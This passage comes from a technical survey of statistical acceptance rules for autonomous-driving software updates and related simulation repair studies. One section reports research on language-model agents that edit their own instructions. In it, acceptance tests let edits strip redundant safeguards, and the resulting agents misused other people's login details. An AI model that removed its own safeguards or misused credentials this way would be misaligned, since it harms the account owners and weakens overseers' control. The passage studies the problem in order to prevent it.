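The no-detected-harm rule differs from the non-inferiority rule only by a sign, but it relies on the optimistic end of the confidence interval. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) works through a case in which the candidate is truly worse by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule releases this candidate 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time. A noisier test makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass, so a company that used it could release more candidates by testing less.

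Checking more kinds of failure can make this problem worse. In a simulation with artificial scores, Zhang and colleagues made a candidate worse by slightly more than the allowed margin in one class of test cases and clearly better in all the others. With 512 cases per class, the no-detected-harm rule released the candidate in 93% of trials when there was one class and in 99.7% when there were 32. The rate rose because, with more classes, the rule used a stricter cut-off for each one to avoid false alarms, which made real harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority rule released the candidate in under 3% of trials in both settings.

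### Combining the tests and choosing the margins

A fix meant to stop a controller cutting across cyclists should reduce that failure, so a superiority test is appropriate for it. Nobody expects the fix to improve lane-keeping or behaviour at pedestrian crossings, so a non-inferiority test is enough for those. Together, the tests allow release only if the candidate is better on the target failure and not worse by more than an allowed margin on anything else.

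Online companies use similar rules when they test product changes on some of their users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) combines superiority tests on the measures a change should improve with non-inferiority tests on "guardrail" measures that it should not worsen. It adds tests for significant deterioration as an extra check.

For driving, Wu requires a minimum gain in the overall score and sets a tolerance for each safety component, so that a gain in one component cannot offset a loss in another. One candidate in the study had the same overall score as the official version to three digits, 0.937, even though their component scores differed. The candidate made more progress and stayed on the drivable surface more often, but it scored lower on collisions, driving direction, comfort and time-to-collision, with the largest fall, 0.008, in time-to-collision.

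A company that checks 32 classes of failure and requires a pass in every one doesn't need a stricter cut-off for each. A candidate that is unacceptably worse around pedestrians can be released only if it passes the pedestrian test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time however it does in the other 31 classes. But requiring a pass in every class makes good candidates more likely to be rejected. One with a 95% chance of passing each of 32 independent tests has only a 19% chance of passing them all.

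Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they tried their rule on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Further training raised average accuracy from about 94.8% to 95.9%, yet the rule rejected every proposed update in all five runs. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of three percentage points. With their cautious bound, an update that matched the incumbent exactly on the test images would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to pass.

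The margin therefore affects both how much harm a release can do and how much testing it needs. When two versions run through the same scenarios, and a fraction *d* of the pairs are discordant, a candidate that is truly no worse passes 80% of the time if the number of scenarios is

N = 6.18 × d ÷ ε².

If 1% of pairs are discordant and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, the test needs about 15,500 pairs. Halving the margin quadruples that to about 62,000. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer wide margins, which require fewer pairs and are easier to meet.

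It is better to choose the margin by how much harm it would permit. The engineers hope the fix will prevent 8 cyclist failures per 100,000 miles. If the margins on other failures add up to 10 extra events per 100,000 miles, all equally serious, a candidate that used them up would make driving more dangerous and could still pass. So the margins together have to permit less harm than the fix is meant to prevent, and severe failures need narrower margins than mild ones. For the most severe failures, testing against such a narrow margin may take more driving than any fleet can do, as the exposure figures for fatal crashes showed. The company then has to rely on staged situations or on checks that the update doesn't change.

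The industry has no agreed figures. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. It describes deciding whether the evidence is enough for a release as a more fundamental problem than producing more evidence. Waymo reviews its releases without a formal pass-fail gate, a process covered in a later section.

Small tolerated losses also add up. If each of ten successive releases raises a failure rate by 2%, and each passes a comparison with its predecessor, the tenth version fails 22% more often than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference version, or giving a series of releases a shared tolerance. Medical software researchers call the problem bio-creep. In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical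 Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval policies with no guaranteed error rate. Policies that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial changes.

### Should a company reject a fix that shows no improvement?

The argument for rejecting by default is that the company knows the incumbent's faults from the road, while the candidate may have regressions that no test has found. If a test large enough to reveal the claimed gain shows none, releasing the candidate would risk new faults for little benefit, and the company would lose almost nothing by keeping a tolerable incumbent. The rule also imposes discipline on engineers, who can otherwise produce plausible changes faster than anyone can check them.

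The strength of this argument depends on the size of the test. The cyclist test was so small that even a fix that worked would probably have shown no significant improvement, so rejecting the fix on that ground alone would reflect the limited test mileage more than the quality of the software.

The argument is also weak if the incumbent has a known serious defect. Rejecting the change then leaves a dangerous version on the road, and further testing prolongs the risk. If companies applied the default strictly to road data, they would reject nearly every repair of a rare and severe fault, because no fleet drives enough to show that fatal crashes have halved. The usual answer is to test in situations where the failure is common. A company can stage or simulate thousands of right turns beside a cyclist, and if a fix shows no improvement even there, rejecting it is reasonable. These tests are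 useful only to the extent that the staged or simulated turns resemble the ones that went wrong.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a strict test for accepting changes that software agents make to their own instructions, but calls the test the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than accepting a bad change.

A company has other options besides these two versions. It can keep the current version but restrict where it drives, for example by routing cars away from right turns across busy cycle lanes, or it can take the cars off the road. It can also return to an older version that did not have the defect, but this brings back faults that later releases fixed, and the older version may not suit roads or maps that have changed since. For new software, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*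 (2026) describes a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company restricts early deployment to contain the risk, then expands it as safe driving supports stronger predictions. The same scheme could suit a promising but unproven fix.

### An expected-harm calculation

A rough calculation of expected harm can help choose between these options. The incumbent cuts across a cyclist 200 times per million miles. For simplicity, suppose that the fix either prevents 40% of these failures (80 per million miles) or does nothing, and that the engineers thought both outcomes equally likely before any test.

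The small test's result of 12 failures against 20 is 2.7 times as likely with a fix that works as with one that does nothing. It therefore raises the probability that the fix works from 50% to 73%, even though it was not statistically significant. The large test's result of 196 failures against 200 lowers that probability to almost zero.

Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that retraining introduced a fault nobody has found, which would do 1,000 points of harm per million miles. The expected cost of regressions is then 100 points. If a cyclist failure does *s* points of harm, releasing the candidate after the small test changes the expected harm by

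100 − 0.73 × 80 × s.

This is zero when *s* is about 1.7. The company should keep the incumbent below that value and choose the candidate above it. Finally, suppose that avoiding most right turns beside cyclists would prevent 90% of the failures but add 300 points through longer trips and more traffic. The table gives the expected harm per million miles.

| Decision | Cyclist brakes (1 point per failure) | Some cyclists get hit (5 points per failure) |
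|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | 200 | 1,000 |
| Release after the small test | 241 | 807 |
| Release after the large test | 300 | 1,100 |
| Keep the incumbent, avoid most such turns | 320 | 400 |

If the failures are mild, the company should keep the incumbent after either test. If they are severe, releasing the candidate after the small test is better than keeping the incumbent as it is, even though the result was not significant. After the large test, keeping the incumbent is better, because the fix almost certainly doesn't work and the risk of regressions remains. For severe failures, restricting operation is the best option after either test, and it gives the engineers time to test further.

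All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be contestable, above all the chance of an unknown regression.

### Looking early and trying many candidates

The error rates given so far apply only when engineers test one candidate and look at the results once. In practice, they watch the counts come in and are tempted to stop when the difference becomes significant. Each look is another chance for a random difference to appear significant. With a cut-off of 0.05 and two equal versions, five evenly spaced looks give at least one significant result about 14% of the time, and ten looks about 19%. If the testing and looks continue indefinitely, a significant result will eventually appear.

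Trying many candidates on the same test set has a similar effect. If 20 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the margin allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials.

Dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates, so that each had to pass at 0.05%, reduced this to 3%, but such a strict cut-off also rejects many good candidates. A company can avoid the stricter cut-off by searching freely on development scenarios, choosing a single candidate, and testing it on scenarios that nobody has used. If the candidate fails and the engineers adjust it, they need new scenarios for the next test, because reusing the old ones would mean fitting the candidate to the test.

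As another safeguard, Wu required improvements to repeat. Wu trained many variants of a module that re-ranks the planner's candidate trajectories, and evaluated 432 configurations, each with two random seeds (the starting numbers for training). None improved on both halves of the validation set with both seeds. The configuration with the best average changed seven of 64 decisions with one seed and none with the other, so it ranked first largely by chance.

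### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Sequential tests let an analyst check results as they arrive without raising the error rate. Older forms fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter cut-off at each. Anytime-valid tests control the error rate however often the analyst checks and whenever testing stops.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. In the version that ZayxShawn uses, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions through the same scenarios. At each discordant pair, the analyst bets half the current stake that the candidate is the version that passed. A repair multiplies the stake *E* by 1.5 and a regression multiplies it by 0.5. In general, for a bet of a fraction λ,

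E becomes E × (1 + λ) after a repair, and E × (1 − λ) after a regression.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, repairs are no more likely than regressions, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The analyst can check the stake after every scenario, accept the candidate if the stake reaches 20, and reject the candidate if the scenarios run out first.

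This flexibility requires more evidence. With no regressions, the stake needs eight repairs to reach 20, whereas a one-sided McNemar test with a fixed number of scenarios needs only five. In the earlier example with 30 repairs and 20 regressions, the stake ends at 0.18, well below its starting value. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a company that tests 100 useless candidates this way should expect to accept up to five.

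*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) extends the method to comparing robot controllers by graded scores, such as the share of a task completed. After each pair of trials, the procedure multiplies the stake by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, each between 0 and 1. A narrow win therefore raises the stake less than a clear one. The procedure chooses ξ, the size of the bet, using only earlier trials.

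They applied the procedure to existing trials of robot arms on household tasks. In five simulated comparisons with a limit of 2,000 trials, it needed 598, or 70% fewer. The best sequential method for simple success or failure needed 1,280. On real robots, the procedure needed 286 of 500 trials. In each set, it reached no decision on one task within the limit, so the reduction comes from the comparisons where the difference was large.

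Road testing breaks the method's assumption that trials are independent and come from the same distribution. For example, a candidate driven mostly in the school holidays could build up a winning stake because the traffic was lighter. Running both versions on the same randomly drawn simulated scenarios comes closer to meeting the assumption. Graded scores also bring back the problem with near misses, since a controller can increase its average distance from cyclists and still hit more of them.

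Betschinske and colleagues assess a road-mileage test that permits optional stopping, which they consider a bigger advantage than any reduction in the miles required. They also warn that passing such a test shows only that a system at the chosen limit, or worse, would seldom have passed, not how good the tested system is.

### What happens when acceptance rules meet noisy tests

Several research groups have compared rules for accepting changes by having a system repeatedly propose changes to itself. They tested language-model agents and robot arms, not cars. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks under written instructions, and each change is an edit to those instructions. The common practice, which the researchers call the greedy rule, is to keep any edit that raises the score on a small set of test tasks.

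ZayxShawn tested small models on school mathematics problems. The starting instructions deliberately included one harmful sentence, so one large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30–42% of them brought no gain on a separate set of problems. The betting rule accepted only the edit that removed the harmful sentence. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, at least 72% of them worthless, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The betting rule accepted fewer than one edit per run.

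The betting rule's strictness was a drawback when there was less accuracy to gain. With a milder harmful sentence, which lowered accuracy by 18 points, the betting rule recovered 14 points on average and the greedy rule recovered all 18. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as the betting rule in the main experiment, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring evidence at all. Each setting had only three to five runs.

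An acceptance rule can also count a regression as worse than a missed repair. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit with *w* repairs and *l* regressions only if it meets three conditions. The weighted gain, w − λl, must be positive, with λ at least 1. An exact test must show that the share of repairs among discordant pairs exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). The edit must also break no more than a set share of the tasks the agent could already do. With λ = 2, repairs must make up more than two thirds of the discordant pairs, so the driving candidate with 30 repairs and 20 regressions would fail the first condition, with a weighted gain of −10.

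Wang and colleagues compared this rule with the greedy one on five benchmarks and four language models. The regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that accepted edits broke, fell in 19 of 20 combinations and stayed the same in the other. On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, it fell from 36.5% to 0% with DeepSeek-V4, and the final score rose from 34 to 49. Stricter acceptance led to better agents as well as fewer regressions, presumably because later edits no longer built on bad ones. However, the rule reuses one validation set throughout a run, so its error rate holds for a single comparison but not for the whole series.

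Neither of these rules protects a safeguard that seems unnecessary during the test. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave agents four overlapping written rules against misusing other people's login details. They first measured how often an acceptance rule lets through an edit that changes nothing. With batches of 40 tasks, the greedy rule accepted 40.0% of such edits, and a paired significance test accepted 1.3%.

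The researchers next proposed deleting the safeguards one at a time. A deletion caused new harm in only 1.6% of the test runs that contained a trap when another sufficient safeguard remained, compared with 42% when none did. Tests of current behaviour therefore rarely detect the loss of a redundant safeguard. In one run, the acceptance rule checked every trap in its batch for new harm and still accepted three deletions. The resulting agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its own model, but in 57.5% when they moved the same instructions to a weaker model.

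The paired test blocked most deletions that would have passed by luck, partly because it blocked most changes of any kind. It accepted a real gain of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, while the greedy rule did so 96% of the time. It did not block deletions that truly raised the success rate, as happens when a safeguard is slow or gets in the way. Larger tests made this worse. When a safeguard lowered the agent's task success by 15 percentage points, all six runs with 20-task batches kept their protection, and all six with 40-task batches lost it. The larger batches gave the test enough power to detect that removing the safeguard raised task success, which was the only thing it measured.

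A car has overlapping safeguards too. A network may have learned to hang back from cyclists while a separate layer of checks also blocks turns across their path. If a fix meant to save time weakens the learned caution, the checks will prevent the collisions and the simulation results may look unchanged. The loss would appear only when the checks failed or a later release altered them. To prevent or reveal such losses, So and colleagues recommend keeping safeguards out of reach of the edits, or testing each candidate with one safeguard switched off at a time. A driving company could do the second by running the candidate in simulation without the checks.

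The last experiment concerns candidates that have hardly been tried. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a robot-arm system in which a language model chooses between a learned controller and a scripted movement. The system retrains the controller from its own experience and tries the new version for up to 25 attempts at a task, with the old one ready to take over. Because the language model can choose other tools, a candidate may get little use. If fewer than five attempts involve it, the system labels the candidate "starved" and discards it. It records this outcome separately from a failure and does not change the notes that guide later attempts.

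Candidates with enough trials had to improve the skills they were trained for and keep both overall task success and success on earlier skills within ten percentage points of the incumbent's. The system rejected five of 12 candidates in simulation. Its average success on new trials was 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for a system that retrained on a fixed schedule and deployed every update, and 64.8% for one that never updated the controller. On one physical task where the system had not triggered retraining, the researchers forced an update, and success dropped from 40% to 20%, though each version had only 20 trials.

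These margins are looser than they appear, because the system compares observed rates without allowing for chance. With 25 trials and a success rate near 70%, the standard error is about nine points, so a candidate that was truly ten points worse would pass the task-success check about half the time. The system rejects a candidate with too few trials overall, but an earlier skill with fewer than five trials cannot block adoption, so the system can adopt a candidate that has become worse at a rarely used skill.

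## Simulation experiments that compare a controller before and after repair

Researchers tried most of the acceptance rules above on software agents and robot arms. For driving controllers, the nearest equivalent is a simulation experiment in which a team repairs a controller, runs the old and new versions through the same scenarios, and compares the results. Most published experiments report how much the repair fixed, but fewer report the new failures it caused.

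### Repair rate and retention rate

The repair rate is the share of the incumbent's failures that the candidate passes. The retention rate is the share of the incumbent's passes that the candidate also passes. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios with 30 repairs and 20 regressions, the incumbent failed 50 and passed 950, so the repair rate is 60% and the retention rate is 97.9%. The 20 regressions are only 2.1% of the incumbent's passes, but they offset two thirds of the repairs because the incumbent passed 19 times as many scenarios as it failed.

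The test set therefore needs many scenarios that the incumbent passes. A team that replays only the incidents that prompted the fix can't find a regression, since the incumbent failed all of them. A set of hard scenes has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports 93 repairs and 20 regressions on 658 hard scenes, most of them cases of leaving the drivable area. The paired test from the section on exposure gives z = 6.9, strong evidence of improvement on those scenes. But the 20 regressions don't show how often the new training breaks an easy scene.

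Randomness in the simulator can also inflate the repair rate. Suppose the incumbent cuts across the cyclist in half of all runs of a certain right turn, and engineers collect 100 runs in which it did. If they run the incumbent again on those turns, it will pass about 50 of them, so a candidate that behaves identically would appear to have a repair rate of 50%. To avoid this, testers can choose the scenarios first and then run both versions afresh.

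### Why the scenarios must be new to the candidate

A network can learn to handle a particular recording without learning to handle the situation it shows. Testers therefore need held-out scenarios, which nobody used to train the candidate, tune its settings or choose it from several versions.

In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), researchers generated simulated traffic that provoked failures and used it to retrain a controller. Failures fell by 100% in one setting and 43% in another on the scenarios used for tuning, but by 30% to 37.5% on a separate test set. In the setting with the 100% reduction, the retrained car's average acceleration rose by 27% on the tuning scenarios but fell sharply on the test scenarios. The researchers interpret this as aggressive evasion of familiar threats and greater caution in unfamiliar traffic.

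Tests of whether a repaired controller has kept its earlier abilities need held-out scenarios as much as tests of the repair do. If engineers mix old, successfully handled scenes into the training data to prevent forgetting, passing those scenes doesn't show that the controller has kept its ability in others. Splitting clips at random isn't enough either, because two clips from the same drive can show the same junction and the same van a few seconds apart. Clips from one drive should therefore all go in either the training set or the test set.

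Choosing the best of several retrained versions by test score is a less obvious way to overfit to a test set. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) avoids this by using as its main result the version after a fixed five rounds of retraining on the controller's own simulated mistakes. It reports the best of ten rounds only to indicate what further training might achieve. The five-round version also scored well on two broader test sets, though its advantage there was smaller than on the hard one. The paper concludes that correcting mistakes did not reduce general competence, but those scores are averages and could hide regressions.

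### Recoverability Policy Editing

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) counted both repairs and regressions on a large set of scenarios. Their method, developed at Tsinghua University, leaves the existing network's weights unchanged and adds a correction that acts only when the car is heading toward danger.

The method rests on a division of the situations the car can be in. The feasible set contains every state from which the incumbent, left alone, would stay safe indefinitely. Some states outside it are already unsafe, and from some others no correction could return the car to the feasible set. The rest form the recoverable set, where the incumbent would eventually crash or leave the road but a different sequence of actions could bring the car back to a state that the incumbent can handle. The edited controller is

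π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) × δ(s),

where π(s) is the incumbent's output in state *s*, δ(s) is a learned correction, and *g*(s) is a gate that is either 0 or 1. With the gate closed, the car drives exactly as before.

Nobody can compute these sets exactly for real traffic, so two networks estimate them. To train the feasibility network, Guan and Li ran the incumbent in simulation and labelled each state 1 if the car finished the run without colliding or leaving the drivable area. If the run failed, they labelled every state up to the failure 0. The recoverability network estimates whether the corrected car can return to the feasible set before it fails, and gives higher values for quicker returns. Guan and Li then used reinforcement learning to train the correction to increase that value.

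On the road, the gate opens when estimated feasibility is below 0.3 and estimated recoverability is at least 0.1. It closes when estimated feasibility rises above 0.9. The gap between the feasibility thresholds keeps the gate from rapidly opening and closing. While the gate is open, the correction shifts points on the planned trajectory over the next two seconds and fades out before the third.

In one example, the car slows as it approaches a red light while another vehicle enters from the side. With the original controller, the car keeps braking and the two collide after 14.1 seconds. With the repaired controller, which makes three brief corrections, the car speeds up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and gets past with a gap of 0.53 metres. When the researchers removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. The repaired run counts as safe even though the car accelerated towards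 a red light, because the definition of failure covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area.

Guan and Li prove that the edited controller stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in the feasible or recoverable set. The proof assumes that both sets are known exactly and that nothing is random. In practice, two networks estimate the sets, so their performance has to be measured.

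### Results on 1,708 scenarios

The test used 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded urban driving that comes with a simulator. The incumbent failed 244 of them and passed 1,464. For comparison, Guan and Li also retrained all the incumbent's weights with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training data they used for the edit.

| | Recoverability edit | Ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|
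| Repaired, of 244 failures | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Still safe, of 1,464 passes | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Newly broken | 13 | 593 |
| Total failures (incumbent: 244) | 140 | 726 |

The repair rates differ by only six scenarios, so a team that tested only on the incumbent's failures would have found the two methods about equally good. But the edit cut total failures by 43%, and the retraining tripled them. (The abstract gives a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which is the repair rate and leaves out the 13 new failures.)

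For the edit, the paired test has 130 discordant pairs and gives z = (117 − 13) ÷ √130 = 9.1. If repairs and regressions were equally likely, the probability of a split this uneven would be less than one in a billion. For the retraining, z = (111 − 593) ÷ √704 = −18.2, which is very strong evidence of harm. Some of the scenarios may be closely related, but even if they came in groups of ten that always changed together, z for the edit would still be about 2.9.

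The retrained controller drove more efficiently but scored much worse on risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The edited controller's average scores on the originally safe scenarios all stayed within half a point of the original controller's on a 100-point scale.

However, the network was retrained only on scenarios in which the incumbent had driven unsafely, so nothing in the data rewarded it for keeping its good behaviour elsewhere. Guan and Li describe the usual measures against forgetting but do not include them in this comparison. A team that used them would probably see fewer than 593 regressions.

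Guan and Li calculate 95% intervals for both rates by repeatedly resampling the scenarios. These intervals account for chance in the choice of scenarios but not in training, and a second training run might produce a correction that breaks 5 scenarios or 30. They call the 1,708 scenarios a test set, but the red-light example is the only one they explicitly say was not used in training.

### When the edit would do more harm than good

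The incumbent failed 14.3% of the test scenarios. No company would put such a car on the road, and the test set was deliberately rich in rare and hazardous situations. To apply the result elsewhere, let *q* be the share of scenarios that are unsafe under the incumbent, *r* the repair rate and *b* the share of safe scenarios that the edit breaks. The edit reduces failures overall only if

q × r > (1 − q) × b, which means q > b ÷ (b + r).

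Here *r* is 117 ÷ 244, or 0.480, and *b* is 13 ÷ 1,464, or 0.0089. The break-even share is therefore 0.0089 ÷ 0.4884, or 1.8%. If the measured rates carried over unchanged, this is what would happen in 10,000 scenarios:

| Unsafe under the incumbent | Failures before the edit | Repaired | Newly broken | Failures after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (the test set) | 1,429 | 685 | 76 | 820 |
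| 4% | 400 | 192 | 85 | 293 |
| 1.8% | 180 | 86 | 87 | 181 |
| 1% | 100 | 48 | 88 | 140 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 89 | 94 |

An edit that nearly halves failures on the test set would multiply them by nine for an incumbent that fails one scenario in a thousand. The break-even point is uncertain because it depends on only 13 regressions. A 95% interval for the breakage rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the break-even share between about 1% and 3%. The same formula gives a break-even share of 47% for the ordinary retraining.

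The measured breakage rate probably doesn't carry over, though, because of how the gate works. While the gate stays closed, the edited car does exactly what the incumbent would do, so in a repeatable simulation it can't fail a scenario that the incumbent passed. The gate opened in 5.81% of the originally safe scenarios, or about 85 of them, and all 13 regressions must be among those. The breakage rate is thus the rate at which the gate opens in safe scenarios (5.81%) multiplied by the rate at which the car then fails (13 in 85, or about 15%).

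Many of the safe scenarios in a hazard-rich test set are near misses, where the feasibility estimate is likely to fall and open the gate. The gate should open less often on quiet streets. If it opened in one in 1,000 ordinary scenarios, and 15% of those still ended in failure, the breakage rate would be 0.015% and the break-even share about 0.03%. Ordinary retraining has no comparable safeguard, because its changed weights also act on quiet streets. The retrained car might well fail less often there, but the method does not ensure this.

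The gate may also open too readily in ordinary traffic. If the estimating networks learned mainly from dangerous scenes, their output could be unreliable in quiet ones. A company could check this with little effort by running the two networks on logs of normal driving, with the correction disabled, and counting how often the gate would have opened. The count doesn't depend on collisions, so a few thousand scenarios would give a useful answer.

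For a mature fleet, even a break-even share of 0.03% is far too high. If a scenario covers a tenth of a mile, the rate of 5.6 reported Waymo crashes per million miles from the section on exposure is about one crash in 1.8 million scenarios. An edit that prevented 48% of such crashes would do net harm if it caused more than one new crash in about 3.7 million scenarios. To rule that out with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 11 million ordinary scenarios without a new crash. This calculation treats crashes as equally serious, which they are not. Simulated failures also don't correspond exactly to reported crashes, but the gap between 1,464 safe scenarios and 11 million is too wide for this mismatch to matter. As the existing controller gets better, the decision depends more on the retention rate, which also becomes harder to measure.

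The remaining failures could help engineers decide what to try next. The gate opened in about 202 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios. The edit repaired 117 of these and failed in the other 85. The gate never opened in the remaining 42, either because the feasibility network failed to detect the danger or because the recoverability network classified the situation as unrecoverable. A lower threshold might open the gate in some of these 42, but it would also open it in more safe scenarios.

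### Generating training data from failures

The usual way to repair a learned controller is to collect more examples of the situation it failed in, which is slow and expensive for dangerous situations. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from Westlake University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, generates the examples instead.

In their system, a model that processes images and text attributes the failure in a scene to other road users, the background or the weather. It then describes training data that might help, such as dimly lit roads with faint markings, and selects matching layouts from existing scenes. A video generator called DriveSora turns these into new footage from six cameras, with vehicle positions already labelled. The researchers fine-tune the driving network on the old and new data together, look for remaining failures, and repeat the process.

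The main test used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. After repair, the collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19% for a driving network called UniAD and from 0.22% to 0.20% for another, VAD. When the researchers retrained UniAD on randomly duplicated scenes instead of generated ones, its collision rate rose from 0.31% to 0.35%. That increase of 0.04 percentage points, twice VAD's improvement, gives a sense of how much collision rates can change for reasons other than the repair.

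Ma and colleagues did count regressions, in a case study of UniAD on the validation scenes:

| Round | Failures left from the previous round | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The number of new failures rose each round. In the third, the system repaired six scenes and broke four, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). Over all three rounds, the total number of failures fell by eight. The p-value for that fall depends on how many of the eight new failures remained at the end. Assuming the original network had passed all eight of those scenes, the p-value is 0.04 if only the four from the last round remained and 0.08 if all eight did. Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests.

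The paper's headline figure, that the system corrects 62.5% of failure cases, is inconsistent with this table. The third round started with 16 failures and 10 remained, so 62.5% matches the share that the last round left unrepaired. Total failures fell by 36%. For Li Auto's own driving network, the paper gives a correction rate of 49.8% but no count of new failures.

The failures that prompted the new data came from the training scenes, and collisions were counted in the validation scenes, so the test is held out in that respect. But the collision rates are open-loop and measure only how often the path planned for the next three seconds would hit something in the recording. On NAVSIM, the benchmark of planned trajectories described earlier, the generated data raised a third network's score from 83.8 to 84.7 out of 100.

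Good results in open-loop tests can hide worse driving in closed-loop simulation. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar cycle of finding failures and retraining, with target scenarios that were absent from the original recordings. After open-loop retraining, AutoVLA, one of the three driving models tested, had a pedestrian collision rate of 74.9% in closed-loop simulation, up from 35.6%. The share of runs it completed safely fell from 59.5% to 22.7%. Open-loop scores alone would not have revealed this decline. Two rounds of closed-loop retraining then improved all three models' ability to complete the scenarios.

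### Repairs written as rules

A team can also repair a car by giving it explicit instructions. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) did this in *FIXDRIVE* for Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS. They gave a language model a picture of the moment when Apollo broke a rule and another from shortly before. The model wrote a small program that changes Apollo's planner settings under certain conditions. One program increases the following distance whenever the vehicle ahead is closer than ten metres. Each repair cost about eight cents and took less than 15 minutes. These repairs adjust a conventional planner, so they don't carry the risk of retraining a network, but the researchers' testing method applies to any candidate fix.

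The researchers began with eight scenarios in which Apollo usually crashed, broke a traffic law or got stuck. The language model wrote 20 repairs for each, and between 15% and 100% of them worked, depending on the scenario. A repair counted as successful only if it passed every time it was tried. A key setting determines how early the first picture is taken, and the researchers chose the only value tested that produced a working repair in all eight scenarios. The results therefore show that working repairs exist for these scenarios, but tests on other scenarios are needed to establish whether the repairs are safe to use.

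Sun and colleagues applied all 22 repair programs to 269 official Apollo scenarios of everyday city driving. The number of completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and the repaired version completed every journey that the original had. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all nine changes being gains would be 1 in 512. Accidents fell from nine to eight, with no new ones. One fewer accident is no evidence that the repairs reduce accidents, because a single change would be a gain half the time by chance. According to the researchers, other road users caused the remaining collisions, typically after the car had arrived and stopped.

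Sun and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times to average out randomness in the simulator, but they give no confidence intervals. They found no regressions in 244 completed journeys. By the zero-failure bound, the true regression rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 244, or 1.2%, so this result does not rule out a breakage rate as high as the 0.9% measured for the recoverability edit.

The comparison of driving style helps reveal side effects. The repaired car stopped for less time on all three maps and drove faster on average, yet its closest distance to other objects increased slightly, so its better record did not come from driving less. Peak acceleration also rose, and estimated energy use went up by a third on one map.

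In *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model adds rules while the car is driving in simulation. Each rule has conditions, such as a short time-to-collision, and one of five actions, such as slowing down or changing lane to the left. When the car has no suitable rule for a scene, the language model proposes one. A learned model of traffic then predicts what would happen over the next five steps, about one second, if the car took the proposed action. The system stores the rule only if all its conditions hold throughout the prediction.

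In 1,000 episodes of simulated motorway driving, the language model made roughly 39,000 proposals. Of these, 18.0% were rejected based on predicted rollouts, and another 2.1% were malformed. Nearly all the accepted proposals duplicated existing rules, so the collection grew only from 88 rules to 145. A manual review found 54 of the 57 new rules consistent with driving guidelines and three too specific to be useful. The car collided in 5.67% of episodes with the new rules, compared with 9.63% with only the original 88.

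This acceptance check is much narrower than a regression test. It tries each rule only in the scene that prompted it, not in held-out scenarios, and looks only about a second ahead. A rule that helps there could cause a crash in another scene that meets the same conditions. As a second safeguard, the system checks every action again with a predicted rollout before the car takes it. The 18% rejection rate does not show how good the acceptance check is, because the researchers did not try any of the rejected rules to see whether they did harm.

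Cui and colleagues don't count the episodes that the new rules repaired or those they broke. Their closest comparison is between episodes in which a new rule fired, 5.4% of which had a collision, and the rest, 5.8% of which did. Traffic differed between the two groups, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the difficulty of the scenes. The results are averages over five random seeds, reported without intervals. If each of the two main rates comes from about 1,000 independent episodes, they differ by about three standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the overall improvement.

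### Good and weak statistical practice

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) handled statistics more carefully than most studies in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*. They tested whether a controller drives better if it also receives a forecast of how soon it will next crash or leave the road. They trained controllers with five reinforcement-learning algorithms, with and without the forecast, on recorded traffic from Waymo and nuPlan.

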